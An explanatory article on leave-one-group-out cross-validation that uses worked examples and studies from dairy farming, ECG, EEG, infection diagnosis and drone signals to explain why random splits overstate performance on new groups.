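# Leave-one-group-out validation: testing whether a machine-learning model works on new years, sites and farms

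## What is leave-one-group-out validation?

Leave-one-group-out validation is a way to test a machine-learning model on groups of data that were left out of its training. A group is a set of rows that share an origin, such as a year, a hospital, a farm, a patient or a source dataset. The tester sets one group aside, trains the model on all the others, scores its predictions on the group set aside, and repeats this until every group has been set aside once. The method is a form of cross-validation, in which the same data are used in turn for training and testing. Researchers use it when a model has to work on new places, people or seasons.

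Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, described leave-one-group-out validation as widespread in applications but knew of no earlier theoretical work on it. Their examples were text classification, where documents come from different authors, organisations and genres, and EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), which vary greatly between subjects.

### Training data, test data and folds

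Each row of a data table describes one case, such as a cow, with some inputs (readings from a motion sensor on her leg) and an outcome (whether she is lame). The model uses some rows, the training data, to work out a rule for predicting outcomes from inputs. The tester learns very little from scoring the rule on those same rows. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that a model that only repeated the outcomes it had seen would get a perfect score and still fail on anything new. The tester therefore keeps some rows out of training to use as test data.

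A single split into training and test data leaves fewer rows for training, and the score depends on which rows happen to land in the test set. K-fold cross-validation reduces both problems. The tester randomly divides the rows into k folds of about equal size, trains a model on all folds but one, and tests it on the remaining fold. The tester does this k times, holding out a different fold each time, so that every row is tested exactly once. The result is usually the average of the k scores. In a scikit-learn example with 150 iris flowers and five folds, the accuracies are 0.96, 1.0, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.0, for a mean of 0.98. The five models serve only to produce these scores, and the model used in practice is normally a separate one fitted to all the rows.

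Assigning rows to folds at random assumes that the rows are exchangeable, as Geras and Sutton point out. Roughly, this means that shuffling the rows would change nothing of statistical importance, because no row is more closely related to some rows than to others. Data on cows can easily violate this assumption. Two cows on one farm share feed, flooring and a milking routine, and often the same person examined them, so they tend to resemble each other more than two cows from different farms do. Machine-learning theory typically makes the related and somewhat stronger assumption that rows are independent draws from one distribution, but this "rarely holds in practice", according to scikit-learn's documentation.

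Test rows are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training rows, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The label depends on what one counts as the distribution. In Geras and Sutton's two-level model, each group has its own parameters, which govern how its rows arise, and the parameters of all groups are drawn independently from one common distribution. Under this model, the cows of a new farm are out-of-distribution relative to the cows in the training data, but the farm itself comes from the same population as the training farms.

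A study of brain scans, *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026), runs both kinds of test. The in-distribution test pools the subjects from all imaging sites and splits them into ten folds, so every site appears in the training data. The out-of-distribution test holds out a whole site.

### The procedure on four farms

Suppose a researcher wants a model that flags lame cows from sensor readings. The data come from four farms, A to D, with 50 cows each and one row per cow. Leave-one-group-out validation then works as follows.

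1. Label every row with its farm.
2. Set aside all 50 cows of farm A and fit the model to the 150 cows of farms B, C and D.
3. Predict the outcome for each cow of farm A, compare the predictions with the truth, and record the score.
4. Discard the fitted model, start afresh, and do the same for farms B, C and D.

That makes four fits. With some invented results, they look like this:

| Fit | Training data | Test data | Correct predictions |
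|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D (150 cows) | A (50 cows) | 45 |
| 2 | A, C, D (150 cows) | B (50 cows) | 44 |
| 3 | A, B, D (150 cows) | C (50 cows) | 43 |
| 4 | A, B, C (150 cows) | D (50 cows) | 28 |

The researcher can report these results by group or as one pooled score. The per-group scores are 90%, 88%, 86% and 56%, which shows that something is different about farm D. The pooled score is the accuracy over all 200 held-out predictions, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Here it equals the mean of the per-group scores because the farms are the same size and accuracy is a simple proportion. With unequal groups or other metrics, the mean and the pooled score can differ. *PsyDrift* (2026), a study that scores brain scans for signs of autism, gives each of its 20 held-out sites equal weight in the average and warns that this average and the pooled score are not directly interchangeable.

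Starting afresh in step 4 means redoing the data preparation and any tuning as well as retraining the model. If the researcher first rescales the sensor readings by their average over all 200 cows, farm A has already influenced the model that farm A is supposed to test. This is called leakage, which happens when information about the test rows reaches the model in training but would be absent in use. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) excludes its held-out patient from training, calibrating the predicted probabilities, choosing the alarm threshold and setting the post-processing. If the researcher also has to choose model settings, that choice needs an inner round of validation within the training groups, known as nested validation.

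Randomly splitting the same cows into four folds also gives four fits, each with the same amount of data: 150 cows for training and 50 for testing. But of the 199 cows other than a given test cow, 150 are in the training data, so on average about 37 of her 49 herd-mates are there too. Under leave-one-group-out validation, none of them are. If farm D has soft ground that alters every cow's gait, a model in the random split can learn this from the herd-mates and apply it to the test cow. On a fifth farm, it would have no herd-mates to learn from. The drop is the random-split score minus the leave-one-group-out score, for the same data, model and metric.

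The arithmetic of the two tests is the same. With K groups, and with Lₖ for the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on group k of a model trained on all the other groups, the leave-one-group-out estimate in Geras and Sutton is

estimate = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K.

Replacing the groups in this formula with random folds gives the formula for ordinary k-fold cross-validation. With whole groups, the formula estimates the out-of-group error, which is the expected error on a row from a new group drawn from the same population as the training groups.

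Riaz, O'Grady and colleagues (2025) ran a study in Ireland much like the one with four farms. In *Comparison of machine learning and validation methods for high-dimensional accelerometer data*, they selected 50 cows at random in each of 11 dairy herds, strapped a motion sensor to one hind leg of each cow, and had the feet examined two weeks later. The final dataset included 383 cows. They tested the same models once with five random folds and once with 11 folds of one farm each. In the second test, every model was trained on ten farms and tested on the eleventh.

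### Variants and neighbouring methods

The method usually takes its name from what is held out. *AgroBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting crop yields, uses leave-one-year-out validation. Each growing season from 2017 to 2024 serves once as the test set, and the reported score is the average over the eight. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) holds out one of five African countries at a time. The seizure study tests on one patient and develops the model on 23 others. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) holds out an entire dataset, one of five used to train software that recognises facial movements. The datasets differ in their subjects, their recording conditions and how often each movement occurs.

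Abbreviations can be ambiguous. LOSO means leave-one-site-out in *PsyDrift* but leave-one-subject-out in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026). You also can't tell from a variant's name which rows are related. According to the tutorial, holding out one recording may leave other recordings of the same person in the training data, in which case the person is not new to the model.

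Fitting one model per group takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of groups. Group k-fold cross-validation places several whole groups in each fold, so 100 farms in ten folds need ten fits instead of 100. Leave-one-group-out validation is the special case with as many folds as groups. *A physics-informed, behavior-aware digital twin for robust multimodal forecasting* (2026), which forecasts the body temperature of cattle, uses ten folds with the individual cow as the group. A cow can be a group in that study because she contributes many rows, whereas in the four-farm example she is a single row.

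Because years come in order, a model can be trained either on all the other years or only on those before the test year. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, applied both of these usual tests to wheat and maize yields for 23 years between 1990 and 2013. In leave-one-year-out validation, they held out each year in turn, both crops together, because the two crops share that year's temperature and pesticide figures. A model tested on 2000 was therefore trained on data from 2001 as well as 1999. In forward chaining, also known as rolling-origin evaluation, they imitated a forecast by training only on the years before the test year. The test year moved from 1998 to 2013, and the training data grew from eight years to 22.

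Leave-one-group-out validation is most easily confused with leave-one-row-out validation, which most of the literature simply calls "leave-one-out". That method is k-fold cross-validation with every row as its own fold. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) traces it to a 1968 paper by Lachenbruch and Mickey. For the four farms, it would take 200 fits, each trained on 199 cows, including all 49 of the test cow's herd-mates. This is even further from a test on a new farm than four random folds are, although it sounds stricter. Baygin and colleagues observe that the two leave-one-out methods are the same only when each group has a single row.

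The shared name causes ambiguity. Dharejo, Kashongwe and colleagues (2025), in *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models*, trained models on three German dairy farms, tested them on the fourth and repeated this until each farm had been the test farm once. They call the procedure "leave-one-out cross validation". Their data began as 5.88 million milking records, so leaving out one row at a time would have been impractical. But a reader has to check the description of the split to know that they left out whole farms.

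Standard software can make these splits. In Python, scikit-learn's *LeaveOneGroupOut* creates them from a column of group labels, and its documentation gives the year of collection as one possible group. In R, a single function described in rsample's *Group V-Fold Cross-Validation* makes one fold per group unless the user requests fewer. The user has to supply the labels. The simplest splitting function in scikit-learn, which most beginners meet first, cannot take groups into account.

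### R² and AUC

Two metrics account for many of the scores in this field. For outcomes that are quantities, such as yields, the usual choice is R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean).

If three fields yield 1, 2 and 3 tons per hectare, their mean is 2 and the squared deviations from it add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Perfect predictions have no error, so R² is 1. Predicting 2 for every field gives squared errors that also add up to 2, so R² is 0. Predicting 3, 2 and 1 gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. The documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score* includes the same three cases. Despite its name, R² is not the square of any particular quantity, and it has no lower limit.

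A model can have a negative R² on a held-out group even if it ranks the fields correctly. Suppose the model was trained in a richer region and predicts 3, 4 and 5 for the three fields. The order and the differences between fields are right, but each prediction is 2 tons too high. The squared errors add up to 12 and R² is −5, worse than for the model that reversed the order. An R² of zero is the score for predicting the mean of the test outcomes for every field, but that mean isn't available when predicting for a new group. R² is undefined for a single row, so leave-one-row-out validation can only calculate it from the pooled predictions.

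For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies report AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two lame cows risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound cows scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first lame cow outranks all three sound cows and the second outranks two, so the model ranks five of the six lame-sound pairs correctly and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A held-out farm with no lame cows has no AUC, because there are no pairs to compare.

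AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. If every one of these scores were 0.2 lower, AUC would stay at 0.83, although an alarm set to go off at 0.6 would pick out one cow instead of two. AUC also doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are, which makes it convenient for comparing groups but can also mislead. Baygin and colleagues construct two sets of patients on which a model has the same AUC of 0.934. The model's alarms are correct 94.4% of the time in the set where half the patients have the disease, but 47.2% of the time in the set where one in twenty has it.

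## Does a leave-one-group-out score predict performance on a truly new group?

On average it does, though it slightly underestimates performance, as long as the new group resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Geras and Sutton derived this result for an idealised model of grouped data. Two later medical studies, one of heart recordings and one of infections, compared cross-validation scores with results on held-out data. In both, leave-one-group-out scores were closer to the held-out results than scores from random folds were.

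### What the score estimates on average

In the two-level model, each farm's parameters, such as how soft its ground is and how strictly its examiner judges a limp, are drawn independently from one distribution. To find the out-of-group error exactly, one would train a model on some farms, draw a new farm from the same distribution, draw a cow from it and record the model's loss on her. One would then repeat this endlessly, with new training farms each time, and average the losses.

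Nobody can do that with four farms, but leave-one-group-out validation comes close because the farms are exchangeable, even though the individual cows are not. All farms are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping any two of the labels A to D changes no probability.

1. The expected loss on farm A of a model trained on B, C and D equals the expected loss on farm D of a model trained on A, B and C. The same holds for every other choice of test farm, so all the terms L₁ to L_K in the estimate have the same expected value.
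2. An average of terms with the same expected value has that expected value too, even if the terms are correlated.
3. Farm D is an independent draw and contributed nothing to the model trained on A, B and C. For that model, it is a new farm.

On average, the leave-one-group-out estimate equals the error of a model trained on K − 1 groups and tested on a new one. Random folds instead estimate the error on new cows from farms already in the training data.

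Neither quantity is quite the one the researcher wants, which is the error on a new farm after training on all K. A small invented case shows how far off each of them is. Suppose that every outcome is the sum of a common mean, a group effect with variance 1 and individual noise with variance 1, and that each group has 50 rows. The model has no inputs and predicts the average training outcome for every row. After training on G groups, its expected squared error on a new group is

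error = noise + variance of group effects + error in the estimated mean = 1 + 1 + 1.02/G.

Only the last part depends on the number of training groups. With as many random folds as groups, the expected values are:

| Groups (K) | Error on a new group after training on all K | Leave-one-group-out estimate | Random-fold estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 2.17 | 2.20 | 1.84 |
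| 20 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

With three groups, leave-one-group-out validation overstates the error on a new group by 7%, and with 20 the difference is negligible. Random folds understate that error by 28% with three groups and by 5% with 20, because the training average contains part of the test row's group effect.

In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, Zhang, Do and Lee (2026) split the error of linear models in a new hospital into the same three parts. In one of their simulations, the group effects had variance 4 and the noise had variance 1, so no model without outcomes from the new group could have an expected error below 5. Spreading the same number of training rows, 200, over 40 groups instead of 5 lowered the error of a mixed-effects model (a regression that allows for group effects) from 5.90 to 5.21. Adding rows from new groups also generally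 helped more than adding the same number of rows to ten existing groups.

Real data can behave similarly. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, a study of models that identify epilepsy in low-resource settings, added training sites one at a time. With a single training site, every AUC on an outside site was lower than every AUC on the training site. As sites were added, performance rose on the outside site and fell on the training sites, until only a small difference remained. When adding a group still improves performance on new groups this much, a leave-one-group-out score understates the final model's performance.

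Geras and Sutton tested their analysis on Amazon reviews from ten product categories, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in each. The task was to tell the positive reviews from the negative ones. They drew two to seven categories for training and another for testing, ran both kinds of cross-validation on the training categories, and compared the estimates with the error on the test category. They averaged the results over 200 draws of categories. Leave-one-group-out validation was somewhat pessimistic and approached the true error as they added categories or reviews. Random cross-validation was optimistic and settled on a different value. (A sentence in the theoretical part of their paper calls random cross-validation the conservative choice, but this experiment shows the reverse.)

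### From an average to one model on one farm

The score comes from K models, none of which is the model the researcher finally uses. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, distinguish the error of a learning method, averaged over possible training sets, from the error of one fitted model. They write that cross-validation is better suited to estimating the method's error, although practitioners usually care about the fitted model's. They expect the two to be similar because the method's error is the average of the errors of the models it produces. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) likewise describes k-fold cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy.

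The score is also an average over groups, while a farmer who buys the system has one farm. In the four-farm example, the mean accuracy was 80% but farm D got 56%. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, worked out a range for the error on a single new group. They train a model on r of the n available groups, test it on each of the others, repeat this for every choice of training groups, and pool the errors. Let q be the value that a share τ of the pooled errors do not exceed. If the groups are independent draws from one population, then for a new group

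probability that the error is at most q ≥ τ × (n − r) / (n + 1).

They applied this to 44 pools of experimental subjects who had stated how much guaranteed money a lottery was worth to them. Each model learned from one pool and predicted the answers in another. The error is given as a multiple of the lowest error any compared method reached when fitted directly to the target pool. For a random forest, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 1.02 to 6.42. For cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh risks, it was 1.02 to 2.62. Each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the error on a new pool. Within most pools, however, the flexible methods had predicted slightly better than the economic models.

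The guarantee weakens as more groups go into training, because fewer remain for testing. In a full leave-one-group-out design, r is n − 1 and the guaranteed probability is only τ/(n + 1), or about 2% for 44 groups. The true probability can be far higher than this worst case, but a leave-one-group-out average still has no useful guarantee of this kind for the next individual group.

### When future groups come from another population

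Everything so far assumes that the new group is exchangeable with the old ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) states the same condition for choosing between models by leave-one-group-out validation. The method assumes that training and test groups come from one distribution over groups, and that the goal is good expected performance under that distribution.

Researchers rarely draw groups at random. Suppose the farms that join a lameness study are mostly large and well run, and the developer then sells the system to small hill farms. The leave-one-group-out score still estimates performance on another large, well-run farm. Hill farms may be harder or easier to predict, so the score could be too high or too low for them. Recruiting 100 more farms in the same way would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to hill farms.

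Andrews and colleagues raise this problem for experiments run at several locations, where researchers may have chosen the locations selectively. If researchers know how much more common each kind of group is among future groups than in the data, they can weight the pooled errors accordingly. Usually they can only put limits on this ratio. If it lies between 1/Γ and Γ for every kind of group, the n + 1 in the formula becomes n + Γ². With 44 groups, one training group and τ = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 91% if the populations are identical, 77% if Γ is 3 and 59% if Γ is 5. Γ cannot be estimated from the data, so it has to be based on knowledge of how the groups were recruited.

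The choice of group also determines what "new" means. Of the 44 subject pools, 30 came from a single paper that compared countries. If each pool is a group, a new group may be another pool from a paper already in the data, but if each paper is a group, it is a new paper with its own design. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with papers as groups and got qualitatively similar results, though the results could differ more in other datasets.

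Hornung and colleagues advise, as a general rule, that the test data in each round should reflect the new observations to which the model will be applied. Instead of drawing hospitals at random, Zhang and colleagues deliberately held out those with the most unusual average length of stay in intensive care, and called this a stress test. The result describes performance in unusual hospitals and probably understates performance in a typical one. No choice of held-out group can test performance in settings that are missing from the data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict cardiovascular risk, warns that leaving out one centre at a time does not guarantee that a model will transfer to populations or types of care not represented among the centres.

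### A test on heart recordings from five sources

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), Leinonen, Wong and colleagues checked both methods against data from a source that neither had used. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources: three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany. Models had to assign 17 labels: 16 diagnoses and sinus rhythm (the heart's normal rhythm).

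They set one source aside for testing and used the other four for training. On those four, they ran random 4-fold cross-validation and leave-one-group-out validation, which also gives four folds. Then they trained a final model on all four sources, measured its AUC on the test source, and subtracted that AUC from each cross-validation estimate. A positive difference means the estimate was too optimistic. They repeated this until each of the five sources had served once as the test source.

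The study compared two neural networks (a ResNet and a transformer) with two simpler methods, logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. The table gives the results for macro-AUC, the plain average of the AUCs for the individual labels. The total error is the root mean square error, which combines the mean and standard deviation of the errors.

| Model | Mean error, random folds | Mean error, leave-one-group-out | Spread, random folds | Spread, leave-one-group-out | Total error, random folds | Total error, leave-one-group-out |
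|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.0005 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random folds overestimated the performance of all four models. Leave-one-group-out validation had a mean error close to zero for three of them and underestimated the transformer's performance. Its errors usually varied more across test sources than those of random folds, but its total error was lower in every case. The same was true for micro-AUC, which pools the predictions for all labels before computing a single AUC. Random folds overestimated micro-AUC by 0.062 to 0.180 on average, while the mean error of leave-one-group-out validation stayed within 0.022 of zero.

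The size of the advantage depends heavily on the model. For XGBoost, the total error fell by about two thirds. For the transformer, it hardly changed, going from 0.040 too optimistic to 0.030 too pessimistic. For the ResNet, the mean error was −0.006 because large errors in both directions nearly cancelled out. A researcher with a single set of sources would typically have been off by about 0.14, which is a large error for an AUC.

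Five test sources are also too few to establish that the bias is zero. Even if the five ResNet errors were independent, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a true bias of 0.05 in either direction would fit the data. The errors are not independent, because any two of the final models share three of their four training sources. The tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* rates the uncertainty of leave-one-site-out validation with few centres as very high. There is stronger evidence that random folds give optimistic scores, because they did so for every model on both metrics.

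Leinonen and colleagues also tested the common case in which a developer has data from only one source. They ran random 5-fold cross-validation on that source and tested the final model on each of the other four. The average macro-AUC estimate was too high in 19 of the 20 combinations of five training sources and four model types. The mean overestimate ranged from −0.008, for logistic regression trained on the American source, to 0.134, for the transformer trained on recordings from Shaoxing and Ningbo. Over all 20 combinations, it averaged 0.055 for macro-AUC and 0.124 for micro-AUC. Leave-one-group-out validation is impossible with one source, so the developer cannot detect the overestimate from the data at hand.

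The sources clearly differed. A ResNet given only the ECG, age and sex identified the correct source for 96.9% of test recordings, while always guessing the largest source would have been right for 42.4%. But the sources are not a random sample of the world's hospitals. More than 70% of the recordings came from China, and one source combined 11 or more hospitals. The Shandong source had no label for sinus rhythm, so the researchers used a model trained on the other four sources to fill it in for abnormal recordings. Shandong was therefore not a fully independent test for that label.

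### A test on a separate hospital

A model can also be tested on data collected separately. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, which concerns patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, recommends leave-one-group-out validation over a test on a single outside study. But it notes that developers usually run the cross-validation themselves, directly after building the model, so the evaluation is not independent.

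Mayhew, Buturovic and colleagues (2020) used both approaches in *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections*. Their model distinguishes bacterial infections, viral infections and other illnesses by the activity of 29 genes in a patient's blood. Many of the authors worked for Inflammatix, the company that developed it. The training data were 1,069 samples from 18 earlier studies, and each study was a group.

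To choose a validation method, they divided the 18 studies into three sets. They used two sets to build many candidate models and rank them, once by random 5-fold cross-validation and once by leaving out one study at a time. Then they tested the 50 best models from each ranking on the third set. The models chosen by random folds scored much lower on the new studies than in cross-validation. The difference was much smaller for the models chosen by leave-one-group-out validation. This is a harder test of both methods than the ECG study, because picking the best of many candidates favours models whose scores were high partly by luck.

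The final model had a leave-one-group-out AUC of 0.92 for bacterial infection against everything else. Mayhew and colleagues then fixed the model and applied it to intensive-care patients at Stanford, whose samples had gone through a different measuring instrument. Among the 109 patients whose diagnosis three physicians agreed on, the AUC was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.93. For viral infection, it fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Among the 70 patients who had enrolled within 36 hours of admission, the AUC was 0.92 for bacterial infection and 0.91 for viral infection, and the researchers concluded that there was little or no overfitting. This subgroup is relevant because they intend the test for use early in an illness. But the intervals are wide, and the bacterial result for all 109 patients is compatible with no drop and with a drop of more than 0.1. A single hospital also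 cannot show whether leave-one-group-out scores are right on average.

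## Why do scores fall when a whole group is held out?

Either the random-split score was too high, or the model really does worse on new groups. Often both are true. There are four common causes, which would look like this on the four dairy farms:

- Copies. The same cow appears in two rows, and a random split puts one row in the training data and the other in the test data.
- Inputs that reveal the group. Each farm's sensors have a slight offset of their own, so the model can tell which farm a cow is from and predict that farm's usual rate of lameness.
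- Real differences between groups. The cows on the new farm may be older, lameness may be more common there, or the same gait may mean something else because the ground is soft.
- Less training data. A model tested on farm D has learned from three farms. Under a random split, it has learned from all four.

Copies and revealing inputs inflate the random-split score. Real differences and a smaller choice of training groups lower the score on the new group.

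### Copies of test rows in the training data

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured the effect of repeated item descriptions on models that assign product codes to purchases, using 1.26 million records from the US states of California and Washington. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test rows had a description that was also in the training data. On the California records, a naive Bayes model (a simple statistical classifier) found the right code for 56.0% of the rows with a familiar description and 31.9% of those with a new one. Its overall score of 45.9% is a weighted average of the two.

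When Gupta kept all rows with the same description on one side of the split, accuracy fell by 5.1 points to 40.8%. This drop is much smaller than the 24-point gap between familiar and new descriptions. Gupta attributes the difference to grouping, which leaves near-copies, such as other products of the same brand, on both sides and also makes the training data more varied. Item rarity probably also contributes. An item that an organisation buys hundreds of times almost always has a copy in the training data, so the new descriptions in a random split are mostly of rare items, which may be harder to classify anyway.

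The drop also depends on the model. The largest drop, 8.6 points, was for a method that finds the most similar training row and uses its code. A fine-tuned transformer lost 3.4 points. On the Washington records, the lookup method scored slightly higher than the transformer on the random split (87.5% to 87.1%), but lower when descriptions were grouped (79.5% to 83.0%). A researcher who relied on the random split would therefore have chosen the model that did worse on the grouped test.

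Test rows that copy training rows are leakage only if the model would not encounter such copies in use. When Gupta trained on earlier years and tested on the latest one, about half of the California test rows still repeated an earlier description. A company that codes its own purchases every year will also keep seeing items it has coded before, so repeats like these are realistic for it. Duplicated rows in crop-yield data are harder to defend, because next year's harvest is not yet in the records.

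### Inputs that reveal the group

A model can benefit from training on other rows from the same group as a test row, even if none of them is a copy of it. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten measurements. Under a random split, the model can learn to label 0.4 as healthy and 0.6 as Parkinson's, and it gets every row right. It is right only about half the time on a person it has never seen, because the slow healthy person resembles the patients and the fast patient resembles the healthy people.

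For a numerical outcome, the size of the drop is easy to work out. Take the earlier invented case of a group effect plus noise, but with variances of 4 and 1, which add up to 5. This time the model has inputs, which reveal the group a row comes from and nothing else. Under a random split with many rows per group, the model learns the mean of each group and predicts it for the test rows. Only the noise is left as error, so

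R² = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

Now hold out one of ten groups. The best the model can do is predict the mean of the other nine, and its squared error has the same three parts as before:

error = 1 + 4 + 4/9 = 5.44

R² = 1 − 5.44/5 = −0.09

R² has dropped by 0.89, although nothing about the held-out group is unusual. The model never learned anything that would help with a new group. Even under the random split, it predicts the same value for every row of a group, so its R² within any single group is about zero. (These figures use the variance in the whole population. In a sample of ten groups, the outcomes vary a little less around their own mean, by about 4.6, and the pooled R² would be closer to −0.18.)

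R² is negative here because leaving out a group with high outcomes lowers the mean of the remaining nine, so the model's predictions for that group are too low. Likewise, its predictions are too high for groups with low outcomes. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) proved in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that the training mean and the held-out outcome are perfectly negatively correlated in leave-one-row-out validation. When they gave models random inputs and random labels, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 and random forests 0.48, where a fair test would give 0.5. A held-out score below chance can therefore come from the design of the test rather than from a harmful rule the model learned.

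Real inputs can reveal the group very clearly. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) examined features that describe the strength of brain rhythms at different frequencies. In 15 people whose EEG was recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people accounted for 70% of the variance in these features, and differences between sessions accounted for 2%. The researchers also trained a classifier only to recognise individuals among another 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. Looking up the diagnosis of the person it recognised gave an AUC of 1.000.

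A model trained on the diagnoses themselves had an AUC of 0.9996 under a random split of two-second segments and 0.939 on new people. Recognising people is therefore enough to explain the near-perfect score, but the features also contain information that carries over to new people. The random-split AUC varied far less between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 against 0.045 for new people. That stability is no reason to trust it, because repeating a split at the wrong level consistently measures the wrong thing, as Baygin and colleagues point out.

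The group doesn't have to be a person. Classifiers of text prompts, for example, can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

### When can a model memorise its recordings?

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) worked out conditions under which a model can score well by recognition alone. The study is about identifying a drone's type from its radio signals. Public datasets for this task usually consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments. All segments of one recording share a drone, a radio channel and background interference. Each recording is a group and has a single label.

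In Shulman's theoretical model, a segment is a point with d coordinates, one for each feature:

segment = class mean + recording effect + noise.

The two classes differ only in the first coordinate, where their means are Δ apart. The recording effect is a random shift shared by all segments of a recording. It is unrelated to the class and changes only the other d − 1 coordinates, with standard deviation λ in each. The noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

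For a segment from a new recording, only the first coordinate is of any use. The best rule is to put a threshold halfway between the two class means. It fails when noise pushes a segment more than Δ/2 towards the other class, so the best attainable accuracy is

Φ(Δ / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If σ is 1 and the class means are about 0.77 apart, the ceiling is 0.65. It doesn't depend on λ.

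A random split offers an easier route. If λ is much larger than σ, the segments of each recording form a tight cluster, and the model only has to learn which cluster has which label. A linear classifier can do this if a flat boundary separates all the clusters of one class from all those of the other. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the probability that such a boundary exists. Take N points in p dimensions with no special alignment between them, and label each one at random. The probability that a boundary through the origin separates the two labels is

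P(N, p) = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, p−1)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For four points in two dimensions, this is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. In general, the probability is 1 if N is no larger than p, and exactly one half if N is 2p.

With R recordings per class, N is 2R and p is d − 1. Shulman's simulation has d = 20 features, so p is 19, and with 8 recordings per class there is always a linear boundary that separates the classes. The classifier can memorise all 16 recordings using coordinates that have nothing to do with the class. Shulman places the end of this regime at about 2R = d, but according to the formula, separation only stops being certain there. The probability of separation is still 86% with 16 recordings per class and 50% with 19, and it is below 0.1% with 32.

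To test the theory, Shulman generated 50 segments for each of 8 recordings per class and compared a random split with one that kept all segments from a recording in the same fold. The table shows balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best achievable score on new recordings is about 0.65.

| Recording effect (λ) | Random forest, random split | Random forest, recordings held out | Logistic regression, recordings held out |
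|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.584 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.571 |

We know the ceiling here, so we can split the drop into two parts. At λ = 8, the random forest's score drops by 0.51. About 0.35 of this comes from the random-split score exceeding the ceiling. The other 0.16 is a real failure on new recordings, because the forest has too few recordings to pick out the one weakly useful coordinate among 19 much more variable ones. With real data, nobody knows the ceiling, so the two parts are hard to tell apart.

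Adding recordings did little to stop the memorising. With λ fixed at 2, going from 2 to 32 recordings per class lowered the random-split score only from 0.999 to 0.972. A linear boundary almost never exists for 64 clusters, but a random forest doesn't need one. Cover's theorem gives a number of recordings below which memorising is certainly possible, but not one above which a flexible model is safe from it.

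Real data show a similar difference between linear and flexible models. In *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) classified 30-second segments of overnight recordings from 94 people who were healthy or had one of four sleep disorders. Splitting the segments at random instead of by patient raised balanced accuracy from 0.392 to 0.491 for logistic regression, from 0.335 to 0.733 for a neural network, and from 0.450 to 0.877 for boosted decision trees.

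Shulman also tested real drone signals from DroneRF, a public dataset with four independent recordings for each of two drone types, AR and Bebop. The metric was macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over the classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's rows that the model labels correctly. Guessing between two equally common classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

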